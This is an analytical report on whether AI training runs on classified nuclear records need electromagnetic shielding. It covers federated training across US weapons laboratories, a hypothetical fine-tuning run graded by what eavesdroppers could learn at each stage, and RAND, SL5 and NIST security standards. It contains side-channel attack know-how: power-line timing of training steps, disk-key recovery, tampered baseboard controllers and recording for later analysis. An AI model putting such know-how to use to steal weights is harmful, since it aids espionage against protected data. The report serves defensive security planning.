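A shielded room is easiest to justify for a short run on a few servers whose data must stay secret for decades. Fine-tuning a language model on classified nuclear records fits that description well. There appears to be no public first-hand account of such a run needing shielding for its emissions, and no evidence that anyone has intercepted one. The run described below is hypothetical and draws on documented projects at the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the Pentagon.

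### Reading secrets and training on them

A language model can use a secret document during inference or training. During inference, software can insert the text beside a user's question for the model to use in its answer. This does not change the weights, so they hold no trace of the document afterwards. Training on the document does change the weights, and the finished model may be able to repeat parts of the text years later.

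Most of the public evidence from the nuclear laboratories concerns using models rather than fine-tuning them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Venado has 2,560 chips, each combining a CPU and a GPU, and had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reported that an OpenAI representative had brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet. Staff at Los Alamos and the two other main nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, put questions to the model from their desktop computers.

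Keating also writes that the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests are now training data for AI, but he describes people querying a finished model, not a training run. Los Alamos National Laboratory built Terrier, another tool on the classified network, to help weapons researchers search millions of documents. Judging by its public description, Terrier also searches documents but isn't trained on them.

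Los Alamos has wanted to train language models for weapons scientists since at least 2024, when Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* described two such projects. One was a chatbot for searching a document repository, and the other was a model that would learn weapons-related subjects to help teach new staff. Los Alamos then had no date for putting classified information on Venado and did not expect to run OpenAI's software there. It was doing both about a year later, so the lack of a published training run in 2026 is weak evidence about what the laboratories will do in 2027.

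A single-pass fine-tuning run processes a report once, while software that retrieves the report to answer a thousand questions sends the text through the chips a thousand times. An eavesdropper who wants the text itself might therefore get more chances from a busy question-answering system. But once a model has trained on the report, someone who steals its weights may get some of the contents without ever seeing the original.

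The two methods can also work together. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, a US Army programme manager, describes fine-tuning a model on classified data inside a computer system with no outside connections, then requiring it to find and cite documents for every answer. He writes as if this work is already under way, but names no model, site or date.

### One model trained at three laboratories

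The documented project closest to a nuclear-data training run is Chandler, a language model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained together in a 2025 pilot. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, each laboratory kept its own data on its own machines. Funding came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

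The method is called federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data for one epoch, which usually means one pass through the dataset. The laboratories then exchange their weights and average them. In the simplest version, each weight in the shared model becomes

w = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the values from the three laboratories. Every laboratory starts the next epoch from the shared model.

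Sandia Lab News describes the datasets as specialised and hard to share but doesn't specify whether any were classified. An NNSA programme director told the newspaper that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets, so the pilot serves that aim even if none of its own data was classified.

Federated learning greatly reduces the traffic between sites. In the earlier fine-tuning example, an epoch has 200 steps. Ordinary synchronised training would exchange gradients at every step, while federated learning would exchange weights once per epoch. If the model had 70 billion 16-bit weights, each laboratory would send about 140 gigabytes per exchange, which takes a little under two minutes on a 10-gigabit line. Someone tapping the fibre between laboratories would therefore see one large burst per epoch instead of the rhythm of the training steps.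 They could still estimate the number of weights from the size of a burst and count the bursts to learn how many epochs the run had lasted.

In the exchange, the documents stay in their laboratories, but the weights that are sent out carry whatever the model has learned. The researchers plan further work to make sure that the model doesn't memorise or reproduce the data. Until they can show that, anyone who obtained the keys to the encrypted links might get some of the information in the documents.

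Demand for such training is likely to grow. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, writes in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to apply AI to science, will use the government's classified datasets for work that includes the nuclear stockpile. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that the programme will use AI to search old results from classified experiments and weapons tests, along with unclassified nuclear research, some of which is still on paper or film. Searching an archive doesn't require training on it, but CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes the laboratories' data as material for training AI systems and reports that all three have begun to integrate it.

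### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes this information to an unnamed US defence official. The companies' models could already read classified material and answer questions about it, but they had not been trained on it.

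Training would take place in accredited data centres, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, officials wanted to test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The report's examples of classified data are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, and it does not mention nuclear records or emissions.

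The plan also risks leaks through the model's answers, which shielding can't prevent. A retrieval system can check a user's clearance before it opens a document, but a model's weights are the same for every user. According to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a model trained on secrets could reveal them, such as the name of an agent, to military users without the right clearance. Because the user would only have to ask the model, this kind of leak is easier to imagine than one by radio.

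### A hypothetical run from documents to stored weights

Suppose a nuclear laboratory fine-tunes a public 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of classified reports. It uses the 64 H100s from the earlier example, in eight servers, so each step takes 8.2 seconds and the run lasts 27 minutes. The room has no special shielding. The observer is outside the room with a radio receiver or a meter on the electricity supply, and has no accomplice inside.

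In the grades below, "demonstrated" means a published measurement shows the effect on real equipment, though never in a classified building. "Plausible" means simulations or experiments on other equipment suggest the effect would occur. "Unsupported" means no published experiment described in the earlier sections comes close to showing the effect.

**Preparing the documents.** Before training starts, staff scan old reports, correct the text and remove duplicates. The data may be most exposed at this stage, because staff open secret documents on ordinary screens. Van Eck's group read a word processor's screen from a car in the 1980s, and nobody has published a comparable recovery of text from a GPU. Modern screens differ from those of the 1980s, and staff would open only a small share of 100 million tokens. Still, a laboratory that shielded only its GPUs would leave its office computers, the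 easier target, unprotected.

**Loading.** The servers read the model and the reports from encrypted disks. An eavesdropper monitoring the power supply would see a few minutes of lower power before the regular cycle begins, and the length of this period gives a rough hint of the model's size. The servers load the reports only once, so the eavesdropper can't average repeated measurements of them.

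The encryption key is more vulnerable because it stays the same throughout. Common disk encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the 100 million tokens, at about 400 megabytes, fill 25 million blocks, and the 140-gigabyte base model fills almost 9 billion. Kocher and colleagues' attack on a smart card's key used only 1,000 recordings. The base model is also public, so an attacker would know what most of the blocks contain, which usually helps in this type of attack. However, a server's processor decrypts many blocks at nearly the same time with dedicated circuits, and disk encryption often mixes a second secret value into each block. Recovering the key from outside the room is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown it on an AI server.

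If each GPU's demand falls from 700 watts to 100 at the end of a training step, the 64 GPUs together produce a swing of about 38 kilowatts. A meter covering only these servers would show it clearly. At a site with several supercomputers, other machines might cause random fluctuations ten times as large. A short run at such a site is hard to notice because even averaging 200 perfectly aligned steps would only reduce those fluctuations to about 0.7 times the swing, which would make the repeating pattern barely visible.

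An observer who does pick out the rhythm learns when the run started, how long it lasted and roughly how many GPUs took part. The base model is harder to identify because the published attacks that recognised a network worked on one chip at a time. Identifying it this way may also be unnecessary, since Los Alamos named the model on Venado in a press release.

Harris and Harris point out that AI servers already contain baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor temperature, voltage and power even when the main machine is off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the world's supply. A tampered controller could time every training step without an antenna. Getting the result out of a room with no outside connections would still take a covert channel rather than a side channel.

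**Evaluations and checkpoints.** If the laboratory tests the model every 48 steps, as in the Llama-2 job described earlier, the run pauses four times. Those pauses may be easier to detect from outside than the steps. A checkpoint from which full fine-tuning can resume takes up about 1.1 terabytes, so each save uses the disk key another 70 billion times, but the attacker has to record the signal during the save.

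The finished weights take up 140 gigabytes, or 0.4 gigabytes if the laboratory trained only an adapter of 200 million weights. The disk holding them emits nothing while it is stored in a safe. Exposure resumes when someone loads the model to use it, because the weights then stay fixed for months and users' screens display the model's answers.

| Stage | That a run is happening | Length and size of the run | Base model | Encryption keys | Data |
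| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing documents | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Plausible | Demonstrated on 1980s screens |
| Loading | Plausible | Unsupported | Plausible, from loading time | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Training steps | Demonstrated at the servers' supply, plausible outside the building | Length as for detection, size plausible | Plausible | Unsupported, since the disks are mostly idle | Unsupported |
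| Evaluations and checkpoints | As for training steps | As for training steps | Plausible | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Stored weights | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Plausible when a machine reads or writes them | Unsupported |

### Why a laboratory needs more protection than a company

A commercial model loses much of its value within a few years as better ones appear, but nuclear secrets keep theirs far longer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a handbook for government staff who review documents, traces the legal category of Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Other national security documents are normally declassified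 automatically on a set date or after a set event, but documents that contain Restricted Data stay classified until a Department of Energy reviewer examines and releases them.

Classified nuclear data can stay secret for decades, so a spy can record emissions now and analyse them later. Capturing a 10 MHz band for 27 minutes takes about 20 million readings a second, or 66 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a memory stick. If someone invents a better method of analysis in 2045, the spy could apply it to the old recording, and much of the data would still be secret. A nuclear laboratory therefore has to defend against attacks that don't work yet, which a company can reasonably ignore. No future method can extract information that the recording doesn't contain, so weakening the signal far enough below the noise also protects against later analysis, while relying on the attacker's lack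 of computing power does not.

The weights may also be classified, because the legal definition covers "all data" on its subjects, in any form, and a model trained on such data may be able to repeat it. Even an adapter has enough raw capacity to store all the training text, since its 200 million 16-bit weights hold 3.2 billion bits and the text contains at most 1.7 billion. Models retain much less than their size would allow, but a laboratory would have to prove that nothing sensitive remained in the weights.

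Such proof would be hard to provide. When agencies declassify historical records, the law generally requires them to check page by page for Restricted Data. Nobody can check 70 billion weights that way, and testing a model with questions shows only how it responds to those questions. The cautious course is to classify the weights at least as highly as the most highly classified document in the training set.

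The model's answers need the same care. The handbook warns that when US experts analyse another country's nuclear programme, even a simple statement about whether a design would work can reveal American knowledge and so become Restricted Data. A model trained on American records might produce such a statement about a foreign report that was not Restricted Data. Every machine that stores or runs the model, or displays its answers, therefore needs protection long after the 27-minute run ends.

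However, protecting the run is fairly cheap, because eight servers fit in a shielded room and a smaller job might need only one. With LoRA, a single server with eight H100s could process the 100 million tokens in about 2.4 hours while drawing about 10 kilowatts. A laboratory fine-tuning a public model can often shrink its run to fit in a cabinet, which a company training a frontier model can't do. Harris and Harris recommend testing new data-centre defences on a system about this size, such as a group of eight GPUs, because engineers can build it quickly and let specialists attack it before anyone scales it up.

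### How officials decide what is required

Three sets of rules bear on such a run, and none of them automatically demands a metal room.

The rules on Restricted Data determine who may use the model. The Department of Energy has two clearances, Q and the lower L. According to its handbook, someone with an L clearance may read ordinary national security information marked Secret, but needs a Q clearance for Restricted Data at the same level. If the laboratory trains on Secret Restricted Data and gives the weights the same classification, all the model's civilian users and administrators need Q clearances. The Department of Defense relies on its own Secret and Top Secret clearances, plus a need to know and special authorisation for information on weapon design. A data centre accredited for battlefield reports would therefore not automatically be allowed to hold this model.

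The run may take place only in a building and on a computer system that an official has accredited for information up to a particular level. The official first checks the site's security, including its walls, locks, alarms, guards and network connections. Moving a machine to a different room or connecting it to a different network can require a new approval, which is one reason a laboratory can't briefly borrow an ordinary AI cluster. According to Vox, Los Alamos moved all of Venado to a classified network, which cut off some unclassified projects that had been using it.

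In the US, a government specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority reviews the risk from emissions. The specialist considers how sensitive the data is, what the equipment emits, how capable local spies are and how much of the surrounding ground the owner controls, then recommends measures such as shielding, filters or a control zone. Most of the detailed emission limits are classified.

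A review may find that full shielding is unnecessary. The public construction rules for rooms that hold US intelligence, issued under Intelligence Community Directive 705, call for radio shielding when the TEMPEST specialist directs it because the building doesn't weaken signals enough before they reach the edge of the controlled area. Those rules don't govern Restricted Data as such, and the Department of Energy runs its own technical security programme, but the same reasoning applies to a nuclear laboratory.

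The protection needed can vary greatly between sites, as a rough comparison shows. It assumes that the eight servers fall into the 120-metre class in which Anderson places most ordinary commercial equipment, and that signals weaken as they do in free space. On a remote campus with a guarded fence 600 metres away, the signal at the fence is 14 decibels weaker than it would be at 120 metres. The reviewer might then ask for filters on the power line, fibre for every data connection and a locked room, but leave the walls unshielded. In a rented suite with another tenant 5 metres away, the suite needs a shield because the signal next door is about 28 decibels too strong, and more than that at low frequencies, where the neighbour is still in the near field.

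If measurements put the servers in the noisier 1,200-metre class, the remote site falls short by 6 decibels and the suite by 48. The best enclosures provide 100 decibels, far more than either shortfall, but a careful reviewer would add a margin for worn door seals, better antennas and the decades the data must stay secret. The reviewer would have to measure the servers first, because the public classes predate racks of machines that draw 10 kilowatts each.

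## How the risk is assessed and what AI data-centre standards require

A company that trains AI on its own data has to decide for itself whether its walls need shielding, while a laboratory that trains on classified data has a government specialist to tell it. Money the company spends on shielding can't go on vetting staff or securing software. Two reports from RAND, an American research organisation, and one from Gladstone AI can help it decide. All three rely mainly on what experts told the authors, since nobody has published measurements of emanations from a large training cluster.

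### How experts ranked the threat

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model's weights, including side channels. It also sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level to match each class. The highest level, SL5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND listed an attack if it found evidence of the attack's use on a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to real cases that remain secret. The last rule suits emanations, because governments keep much about them secret, but it means readers can't check the evidence for some of the listed attacks.

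RAND interviewed 32 people, including six national security officials and eight senior security staff from leading AI companies, and asked how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. The published scores are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so a score for a specialised attack could come from a few opinions. An average can also hide disagreement between people who have seen secret evidence and people who haven't.

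RAND's report covers only weights, the secret that side channels reveal least well. RAND left out architecture partly because it is harder to protect. An architecture contains little information, many employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it.

RAND returned to this problem two years later in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which studied how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A stolen insight can be very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance. An attacker who recovers an architecture from emanations may gain such an insight, but won't learn from the architecture why it works or how to train it.

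The new list has 44 attack vectors. Participants in the study rated human spying, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include emanation shielding among the measures for the top two security levels, alongside government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. This suggests they see interception mainly as a problem for developers who expect to face states. They don't recommend a particular level and accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its insights.

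Harris and Harris give emanations more prominence in the Gladstone report, though they don't name the specialists they interviewed. They describe a private demonstration that recovered a small model's architecture from its power use. The result is plausible, because Maia and colleagues had already reconstructed networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable during inference. But outsiders can't check the demonstration, and it doesn't show that the method would work on a large model during training.

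Harris and Harris also advise building data centres far from cities. Spies have fewer rooms to rent and fewer places to park unnoticed near a remote site, and its owner can afford to fence off more land. However, a remote site may leak more information through its electricity supply. A large cluster in the countryside may be the biggest load on its line, so the fluctuations from training would stand out more than in a city, where thousands of other customers add their own.

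### The case for other defences first

A spy will usually take the cheapest route that works. Suppose, using invented figures, that bribing an engineer costs $1 million, exploiting a software flaw costs $3 million and intercepting emanations costs $10 million. Shielding the building does not stop a spy who can use either of the first two routes. It starts to matter only when the developer has raised the cost of both above $10 million.

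The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members of the US Congress, made a similar argument about emanations in general. In *Background on TEMPEST*, Jaikaran and Benson (2026) wrote that ordinary cyberattacks work so well that attackers need indirect methods only in the most unusual circumstances. They added that receivers are easy to buy, but less is known about how much skill a real attack takes and how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to real targets.

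The argument is stronger for AI because side channels are best at revealing a model's architecture, which an insider can also easily pass on. Developers of open models publish their architectures anyway, and even a secret architecture is worth less than the weights, which an attacker might get with a stolen password.

Jaikaran and Benson also think cloud computing has incidentally reduced the risk. Data centres run many machines at once, which masks the signals of any one machine, and they tend to be large, well-protected sites. This argument is good when a data centre serves hundreds of unrelated customers, but weaker when the site is built for a single synchronised training run.

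### The case for shielding early

Emanations matter more once a developer has blocked easier routes of attack. In 2024 RAND assumed that companies would keep their best models online for customers, which limits how far those models can be isolated. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, is instead designed for a laboratory whose models are worth more for automating its own research than for sale. It would put such a laboratory on a network with no outside connections.

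Thiergart and colleagues also propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights, but they haven't yet chosen a figure. At a limit of about 35,500 bits a second, stealing 70 billion 16-bit weights would take at least a year. The side channel in the earlier example, at −30 decibels, could in theory carry 40% as much without passing through the limiter. A developer who installs such a limiter therefore has good reason to measure side-channel leakage as well.

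Interception can also be harder to detect than hacking, because a receiver only picks up signals. Jaikaran and Benson write that a spy who collects emanations avoids the risk of planting malware or placing a sensor nearby, and they mention radio reception from as far as a mile away in good conditions. Published experiments on AI hardware don't support anything close to that range. ModelSpy, which attacked inference, was already failing at seven metres. A spy who wanted more than the pattern of power draw on the power line would probably have to hide a device close to the machines, where guards might find it.

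States may have better methods that they keep secret. Van Eck published his attack on computer screens in 1985, but the NSA did not declassify its account of Bell's wartime discovery until 2007. The lack of a published attack on a training cluster is therefore weak evidence that no state can carry one out. But secrecy is not evidence of success either, since the public record would look the same if several states had tried and given up.

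Construction times provide a more practical argument, since a data centre may take years to build and then stay in use for a decade or more. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, and therefore devote their first draft to measures that need years of planning. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, says government bodies should assess emanation threats as early as possible in a project, because changes always cost more after the design is finished. How much more is uncertain, as the disagreement over retrofitting shows.

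A rough calculation suggests that shielding can be worthwhile even if it prevents few thefts. At the top of MIRI's estimate, an enclosure's components cost 0.5% of the racks' price. If a model is worth as much as the racks, the enclosure pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the model by 0.5 percentage points. If the model is worth ten times as much, 0.05 percentage points would be enough. The real thresholds are higher because MIRI's estimate leaves out some costs.

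The two cases conflict less than they seem to. A developer whose weights sit on an internet-connected network gains little from a shielded room today. But if it is designing a building that it may eventually isolate from the internet, it can leave space for filters and shielded walls now and decide later whether to install them.

### Evidence that would settle the argument

The most useful test would be a real training run on data-centre GPUs, done with the owner's cooperation, with emissions recorded from the next room, the car park and the power line. Reporting only whether an attack worked wouldn't be enough, because a state might have better antennas and software than the testers.

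The testers should instead publish the signal-to-noise ratio at each position. If it were −60 decibels at the fence across a 10 MHz band, the theoretical limit on what an eavesdropper there could receive would be about 14 bits a second. A state that could improve reception by 40 decibels would raise that limit to about 144,000 bits a second. The developer could then work out how much shielding to buy against such an attacker.

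If even excellent equipment picked up only very weak signals at the fence, that would be a reason to give emanations a low priority. Another would be a test in which a developer hired a team to steal a secret architecture by any means, and the team succeeded through an employee or a stolen password. Investigations of real thefts would help too, but they are likely to understate the threat from emanations, because a receiver in a parked van doesn't leave traces in a computer's logs as hackers often do.

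The case for shielding early would be stronger if researchers recovered a network's layers from a multi-GPU server during training, especially with a receiver in another room. Finding a hidden receiver or a tampered power meter at an AI site would be stronger evidence, because it would show that someone thought the method worth the trouble. Emanations would also become a higher priority if other routes proved harder, for example if professional attackers repeatedly failed to get into an isolated laboratory through its software and staff, even if the signals were no easier to read.

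### Rules in force

US rules on emanations mainly bind organisations that handle classified information. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026) reproduces a security checklist item that rates failure to implement "required TEMPEST countermeasures" as medium severity. The item refers to a national policy on compromising emanations and a separate instruction for facilities, both from 2004. Under the general rule, a TEMPEST specialist decides which countermeasures each site requires.

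Jaikaran and Benson found no public information about a uniform policy for reducing TEMPEST risks across the federal government. The Department of Defense and the Department of Energy both mention TEMPEST in their rules, but Jaikaran and Benson couldn't tell how widely either department follows them or whether anyone checks. The 2004 documents show that a written national policy exists, so the uncertainty is about how consistently agencies apply it.

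Outside classified work, an organisation can adopt PE-19, a control against leaks through electromagnetic emanations in NIST's general catalogue of security measures. But according to *PE-19*, a guide by the security company UpGuard, the control isn't in any of NIST's baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems of low, moderate or high importance. A data centre can therefore meet even the baseline for high-importance systems without doing anything about emanations.

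*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published by the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that current standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. Until there is a standard for AI data centres, it suggests starting from a proven set of controls, such as NIST's high-impact baseline, and documenting where AI hardware needs something different. That baseline doesn't include PE-19, so a developer following this advice would have to add it.

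### What the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 Standard goes furthest on emanations, but it is a non-binding preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). It applies to companies facing an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from AI companies and former government officials contributed, though Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole text.

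The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where staff and machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Red Zones need TEMPEST countermeasures "pre-engineered into construction to the maximum extent practicable". These are radio shielding around the perimeter, dedicated power-conditioning equipment, and a ban on wireless devices. As written, these requirements are stricter than the public rules for rooms that hold US intelligence, which don't require radio shielding at every site.

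Thiergart and colleagues write that "dedicated power conditioning prevents power-line analysis". This is too optimistic for a training run, because no filter can remove the rhythm of the training steps. A developer would also need batteries or dummy work, neither of which the TEMPEST clause mentions.

The clause also calls for companies to follow TEMPEST/1-92, a 1992 US government memorandum whose title describes laboratory test requirements for electromagnetic emanations. The reference list links to a copy on a hobbyist website. Jaikaran and Benson write that the technical specifications for controlling TEMPEST risks aren't public, so a private company might not be able to find out which limits its equipment has to meet.

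For the machines that process the weights, the draft adds shielded racks built to an NSA specification. An appendix lists as open questions whether those racks need the full specification or a reduced one, which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to, and whether isolation should apply to a rack, a room or a whole building. The answers will determine much of the cost. MIRI doubts that 100 decibels of shielding can be reached around AI racks, so the choice between the full and reduced specifications could determine whether companies adopt the standard.

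The company that pays for the shielding would also certify the result, through its own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as another open question whether private certification gives as much assurance as a government inspection.

An office outside the data centre must also be a Red Zone if it has access to protected information. The draft gives San Francisco as an example location. Such an office may need shielding more than a remote data centre does, because it has neighbours on the other side of the wall and its staff display secrets on screens.

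For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Both must meet FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Jaikaran and Benson point out that the 2001 version of this standard mentioned TEMPEST, but the 2019 version, which the draft uses, does not. A certificate therefore doesn't by itself show that a device protects its keys against interception, so buyers should check this separately.

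### NIST leaves the building for later

NIST published its own draft guidance for AI data centres on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), has no provision on emanations, TEMPEST or shielding. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling systems to a separate initiative, so the omission doesn't mean that NIST has dismissed the problem.

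Guo and Tomlinson mention side channels in three places, none of which concerns signals that leave the building. They warn of attacks between customers who share hardware, side-channel attacks on virtual machines, and passwords leaking from the small controllers that monitor each server. The first warning covers attacks such as the one Kim and colleagues carried out on a shared GPU during training.

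One of the draft's main suggestions is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere outside a protected part of the processor. This would stop a dishonest data-centre operator from copying the weights out of memory. It does much less against emanations, because the chip still has to decrypt the data to calculate with it, and the signals it emits while calculating depend on that data.

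Even a final version would be voluntary for private companies. NIST's guidelines also don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve, so a nuclear laboratory's classified cluster would follow other rules.

| Document | Status | Whom it binds | Provision on emanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National TEMPEST policy and facilities instruction | In force | Government bodies and contractors with classified information | Countermeasures that a specialist considers necessary |
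| NIST control PE-19 | Final, but in no baseline | Organisations that adopt it or whose customers demand it | Protection against electromagnetic leaks |
| SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues | Preliminary draft | Nobody | Shielded Red Zones, conditioned power and shielded racks |
| SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson | Initial public draft | Nobody | None |
| RAND's levels for insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Descriptive framework | Nobody | Shielding at the top two levels |
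| Gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation | Proposal | Nobody | Identifies the lack of sufficient controls |

### A request for a new federal review

On 4 March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate surveillance through emanations. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) published their letter with Jaikaran and Benson's memorandum attached. TechSpot's *Lawmakers launch probe into hidden "eavesdropping" risks in modern computers* overstates this, because the letter only requests an investigation.

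GAO last reviewed the subject in 1986, when it looked at the Department of Defense's programme and recommended clearer policies. The department clarified them and GAO closed the matter. Judging by the unclassified report, GAO didn't assess whether the countermeasures worked.

Wyden and Brown want GAO to establish how serious the threat is to the government, companies and the public, and how well the government protects its own information. They also ask what more the government could safely publish, what it would cost manufacturers to build protection into phones and computers, and whether the law should require them to.

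Neither the letter nor the memorandum mentions AI. The letter's closest reference is Wyden and Brown's warning that foreign states could use emanations to steal strategically important technologies from American companies. The letter and the legal part of the memorandum mainly cover consumer electronics. Jaikaran and Benson found no federal law aimed at TEMPEST risks in consumer goods generally, though broader powers over unfair business practices and radio equipment might sometimes help. They did not examine what powers the government might have over an AI company's data centre.

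Wyden and Brown also argue that more people could carry out these attacks than RAND's framework suggests, because academic publications have put the methods within reach of criminals, surveillance mercenaries and private investigators. The experiments on AI hardware give this view limited support. Maia and colleagues used a cheap sensor, but they also needed access to the server and extensive profiling, and a criminal would find it easier to break in with stolen passwords.

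If GAO takes up the request, its review could help AI developers even without mentioning them. The review could cover machines such as Los Alamos's Venado when assessing how well agencies protect classified information. If the government also decided it could safely release some of its emission limits, companies trying to follow the SL5 draft could test their equipment against them.
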